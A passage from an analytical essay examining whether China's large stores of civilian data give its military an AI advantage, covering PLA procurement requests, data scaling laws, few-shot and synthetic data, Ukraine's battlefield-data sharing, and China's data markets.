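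CSET's study of more than 9,000 requests for proposals comes closer, because some of the requests specify the data. The last column of the table is an inference from the descriptions.

| What the PLA asked for | Civilian data involved | Likely role of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of unrest and political tension | News, social media and business data | Training a model and feeding it current information |
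| A picture of normal traffic at sea | Position signals that ships broadcast for safety | Training a model to notice unusual movements |
| Identification of military platforms | Images from civilian and foreign-owned satellites, combined with military ones | Mostly input for a trained model |
| Tools for influencing people online | Posts, social circles and communication patterns | Mostly material to search and analyse |

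The ship-tracking requests are the best counterexample to the 2020 argument. The signals are civilian, the model learns from them directly, and the result could help the PLA Navy find ships that behave oddly. But ships broadcast these signals openly, so other countries can collect them too. Much of the other data in the table is also foreign or public. The requests therefore show that the PLA is seeking military uses for civilian data, but not that it benefits from the amount of domestic data China has. The researchers couldn't establish whether the PLA adopted any of the resulting systems.

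Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, found in 2025 that China trails the United States in civil-military integration, although many writers on the Chinese threat assume that the PLA draws on its civilian economy more easily than American forces draw on theirs. If Ding is right, Beijing's greater legal power over its companies has not yet given its armed forces an overall lead in using their resources.

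## Does military AI still need large stores of real-world data?

The last question in "Messier than Oil" was whether big data would stay relevant. According to CSET's summary, some emerging methods might make it less relevant but may not suit military needs. The Batch named two of these methods, few-shot learning and synthetic data, in *The Geopolitics of Data*, its item on the paper. If they worked well enough, a country would gain little from a huge store of data, even if all of it was relevant.

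### What four times the data buys

Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, measured how much a larger dataset helps. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, took large datasets for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They shuffled each dataset, cut it into portions that roughly doubled in size, trained models on each portion and tested them all on the same held-back examples. The error followed a power law:

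error = a × N^(−b)

N is the number of training examples, a is a constant that depends on the problem, and b determines how fast the error falls. Most theoretical work had predicted that b would be 0.5 or 1. In practice it was usually between 0.07 and 0.35, so extra data helped much less than predicted. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) lists several later studies that also found power laws for images and language.

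China has about four times as many people as the United States, so four is a natural ratio to try. The figures below illustrate the formula and don't describe any real military system.

| Value of b | Error left with 4 times the data | Error left with 100 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 63% | about 1,000 times as much |
| 0.3 | 66% | 25% | about 10 times as much |

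If a model misidentifies 10 percent of ships, quadrupling its training data would reduce that to 8.7 percent in the first case and 6.6 percent in the second. The last two columns show why volume still matters. In the earlier example of two navies, Country A had a hundred times as many photographs as Country B, and once it had labelled them all, it might make only a quarter as many mistakes as B.

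That calculation assumes that the extra photographs are as relevant and as well labelled as the first ones. Hestness and colleagues shuffled their datasets to make the portions alike. A navy can't be sure its data will be like this, because its next million photographs may come from the same harbour as its last million. The formula also fails for very small and very large datasets. A model trained on very few examples does little better than guess, and with enough examples its error stops falling, perhaps because some photographs are too blurred for anyone to read.

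Hestness and colleagues also found that better model designs reduced the error without changing b. So if b is 0.1, a design that cuts the error by 13 percent makes up for having only a quarter as much data.

### Learning from a few examples

Few-shot learning means learning a new category from a handful of examples. Suppose an air-defence unit has five photographs of a new enemy drone. An engineer can start with a model already trained on millions of other pictures to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar objects get similar lists. The engineer runs the five photographs through the model and averages the resulting lists. The program then labels any new picture as the drone if its list is close enough to that average.

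A 2021 CSET report covered such "small data" methods. Chahal and her CSET colleague Helen Toner also argued in *Scientific American* for transfer learning, which includes fine-tuning. In *Don't Neglect 'Small-Data' AI*, a 2023 Defense One commentary, the analyst Vincent Carchidi argued that China's supposed advantage was "only true if big data AI is the only game in town". He hoped that the Pentagon would eventually replace some deep learning systems with ones that combined deep learning with methods inspired by human reasoning.

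But transfer learning still needs a large dataset at the start, even if somebody else collected it. The technique therefore weakens the case for hoarding military data much more than the case for big data in general.

The method works badly when the starting model has learned the wrong kind of similarity. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) reviewed this problem for two defence research institutes, TNO in the Netherlands and FOI in Sweden, in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*. They noted that even large general-purpose models lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, especially in niche fields. Models that link pictures to text have learned mainly from ordinary colour photographs, so they may be a poor starting point for the thermal images a drone records at night. Five examples can also mislead the program by chance, because if all five show the drone against a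 cloudless sky, the program may partly be recognising the sky.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training data generated by a simulator or another model instead of collected from the real world. For example, an engineer can put a digital model of a tank into thousands of computer-generated scenes, varying the weather, background and camera angle. Nobody has to label the pictures by hand because the tank's position in each scene is already recorded in the program.

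There is decent evidence that synthetic images help. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite earlier work by Heslinga, one of their co-authors, in which adding many simulated pictures of military vehicles to a small set of real ones improved detection, and making the simulated pictures more varied improved it further. Other researchers have inserted rare types of vehicle into drone footage. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) describes a newer approach that trains an image generator for each class of vehicle. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that a handful of real examples was enough for the generators to produce useful training pictures.

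The main weakness of simulated data is that it differs from battlefield data, a form of distribution shift. A rendered tank may lack the mud, damage and improvised armour of a real one, and the model may rely on details that exist only in the simulation.

Work on radar shows how a favourable test can hide the gap between simulated and real data. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) concerns synthetic-aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes received by a moving aircraft or satellite. A public dataset called SAMPLE pairs real radar images of vehicles with simulated ones, with 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing. Its images cover only 70 of the 360 degrees from which a radar might view a vehicle, and it includes no variants of any vehicle type. Its creators used detailed information about the real vehicles to make the simulated images match.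 An enemy won't supply that information, and its vehicles may differ considerably from the digital models.

The successful vehicle studies used synthetic pictures to supplement real ones. An army with only synthetic pictures would also have trouble finding out whether its model worked, because it would need real pictures to measure the gap between the model's performance on synthetic and real ones.

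### Training in simulation

Some models can learn without any stored dataset. In reinforcement learning, a model acts in a simulated world, receives a score for the outcome and is adjusted to score higher. For example, simulated patrol boats could hunt a simulated submarine a million times without any exercises at sea.

But the model learns whatever tactics win in the simulator. If the simulated submarine always turns away from sonar, the patrol boats may learn a tactic that a real captain could defeat by turning towards them. To make the submarine behave realistically, engineers need to know how real crews behave and how sound travels through real water, so they still need some real-world data to build the simulator.

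Vasankari (2026), in *War Machine Learning*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Turku in Finland, similarly concluded that data was the main constraint on military AI. This is a stronger claim than any in CSET's summary six years earlier. Vasankari, a former naval officer, had studied reinforcement learning for tactical decisions in coastal naval warfare and co-written a review of its uses in defence. This research found that a lack of realistic simulators and operational data made it hard to transfer the results to the real world. In a separate study of sonar images, models failed because the sensor data was poor.

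### Ukraine's battlefield footage

The interest in Ukraine's combat data suggests that militaries don't consider simulation an adequate replacement for real-world data. In March 2026, Ukraine opened its battlefield data to allies who wanted to train AI for drones, as Reuters reported in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026).

More than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, collecting many terabytes of footage a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. The training platform, Avengers Labs, has a much smaller dataset of 5 million annotated frames, mostly from DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to follow and manage the battle. Filming at 30 frames a second, 9,000 drones would record that many frames in less than 20 seconds.

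Even so, a few million labelled frames seem useful. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, says that a system trained on them processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. The 70 percent is hard to judge because the ministry doesn't give a false alarm rate, and a system can detect more targets by flagging more objects, including ones that aren't targets.

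Ukraine lets others use the data without handing it over. Companies need a licence, and their owners and managers must have no ties to Russia. They train their models inside a secure environment and can't download the frames. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the data is also anonymised and released after a delay to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

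Several groups now have access to Ukrainian data:

- More than 100 Ukrainian companies use a separate platform, Brave1 Dataroom, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The American company Palantir helped create it. Its ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets help developers build drones that intercept other drones.
- Germany agreed in April 2026 to a partnership giving it access to data from DELTA and other systems, as Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, reported.
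- Britain became the first foreign partner to join Avengers Labs, under an agreement signed in August. Its defence ministry has invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, especially technology that works when communications or satellite navigation fail.
- Denmark joined in November, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). It can train its own models on the platform.

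These agreements are better evidence that the data is in demand than that it improves models. The announcements don't compare models trained with and without the Ukrainian frames. The governments also have diplomatic reasons to cooperate. Britain offered its universities, researchers and technology companies in return, as part of a 100-year partnership with Ukraine, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. The first technology due from that deal is a system that uses buried fibre-optic cables to detect intruders at British bases, rather than an autonomous drone.

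The developers who spoke to Euromaidan Press disagreed about how much the volume of data matters. One, who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard and goes by "Walrus", said the difficulty was getting enough properly labelled and cleaned data, rather than enough raw data. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, credited his system's performance partly to training it on millions of videos. The power law makes both views plausible, since more data helps if the labels are good. Another National Guard developer pointed out that spotting a long-range attack drone from far away is a different problem from tracking a small quadcopter at 200 metres, and that each needs its own training and testing.

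The age of the data also matters. Russian crews add cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles, so a model trained on older pictures may no longer recognise a tank, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*. Even a large store of data would therefore lose value if a military stopped collecting. Simulators also go out of date, because engineers can't add a new type of cage until someone has seen it.

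China has no comparable war from which to collect footage, but it might get some from Russia. Euromaidan Press speculated that Beijing could give Russia cloud storage in exchange for useful data. Russian footage of Western-made vehicles in Ukraine could interest the PLA, though it would contain little information about ships near Taiwan.

### Factory data and China's data markets

A newer version of the argument for a Chinese advantage relies much less on data from shoppers and their phones. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission staff paper that the commissioners don't necessarily endorse, argues that the open web is largely used up and the scarce data is inside companies and institutions, such as factory records and machine readings. China is trying to put this kind of data to use.

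The agency in charge, the National Data Administration (also translated as the National Data Bureau), is working with 26 ministries to build datasets. It promotes an "AI-Ready" standard that grades datasets on whether engineers can use them with little preparation and whether they measurably improve a model. Its director reported more than 500 petabytes of high-quality datasets by September 2025. China has also set up exchanges where organisations can buy and sell data. The share of data transactions made through or registered with these exchanges rose from under 5 percent in 2021 to around 20 percent in 2024.

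Robotics is the most interesting area for military purposes. State-funded centres in Beijing, Shanghai and elsewhere employ people to train robots, and China's many factory robots produce data about handling physical objects that no one can copy from a website. A draft Chinese plan for industrial datasets, which CSET translated, also covers AI that acts in the physical world. The plan describes data as "fuel", which is similar to the comparison of data to oil.

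The markets have worked less well than planned. The Commission's staff found that datasets on local exchanges were often duplicates or low-quality, and that 85 percent of the data on open government platforms was incomplete as of 2023. Large technology companies don't want to share data they regard as a competitive advantage. Estimates put China's whole data market at more than 200 billion yuan a year, with only a few billion traded on the largest established exchanges.

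NSDPI's *China's AI/ML Data Environment* (2025), a study from the University of Virginia, had already identified some of the obstacles: data that organisations don't share with each other, local governments that protect their own interests, and worldwide competition for AI talent. NSDPI's researchers called China's effort a high-stakes gamble. The Commission's staff were more optimistic a year later, mainly because they thought Beijing kept adapting its policies to such problems.

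This argument avoids part of the criticism in "Messier than Oil". The argument concerns particular kinds of data, and the "AI-Ready" standard resembles the experimentation phase, since both depend on whether someone can train a model with the data now. But the 500 petabytes are another national total, which doesn't show how much of the data concerns robots or whether it would help a robot on a battlefield.

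The military link is also mostly an assertion so far. The Commission's staff write that Beijing is using data to improve its military capabilities, but their detailed examples include drug deliveries in Wuhan and food safety at catering businesses. A robot trained to move boxes in a warehouse might need little retraining to load ammunition in a depot. Evacuating a wounded soldier under fire would be much harder, and warehouse data contains nothing like it. A useful test would compare a robot trained on the factory data with one trained without it on the same military task.

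Factory data could also help China build drones faster and more cheaply, without making the drones any more intelligent. That production advantage could matter a great deal in a long war, but "Messier than Oil" limited its claim about commercial data to operational AI.
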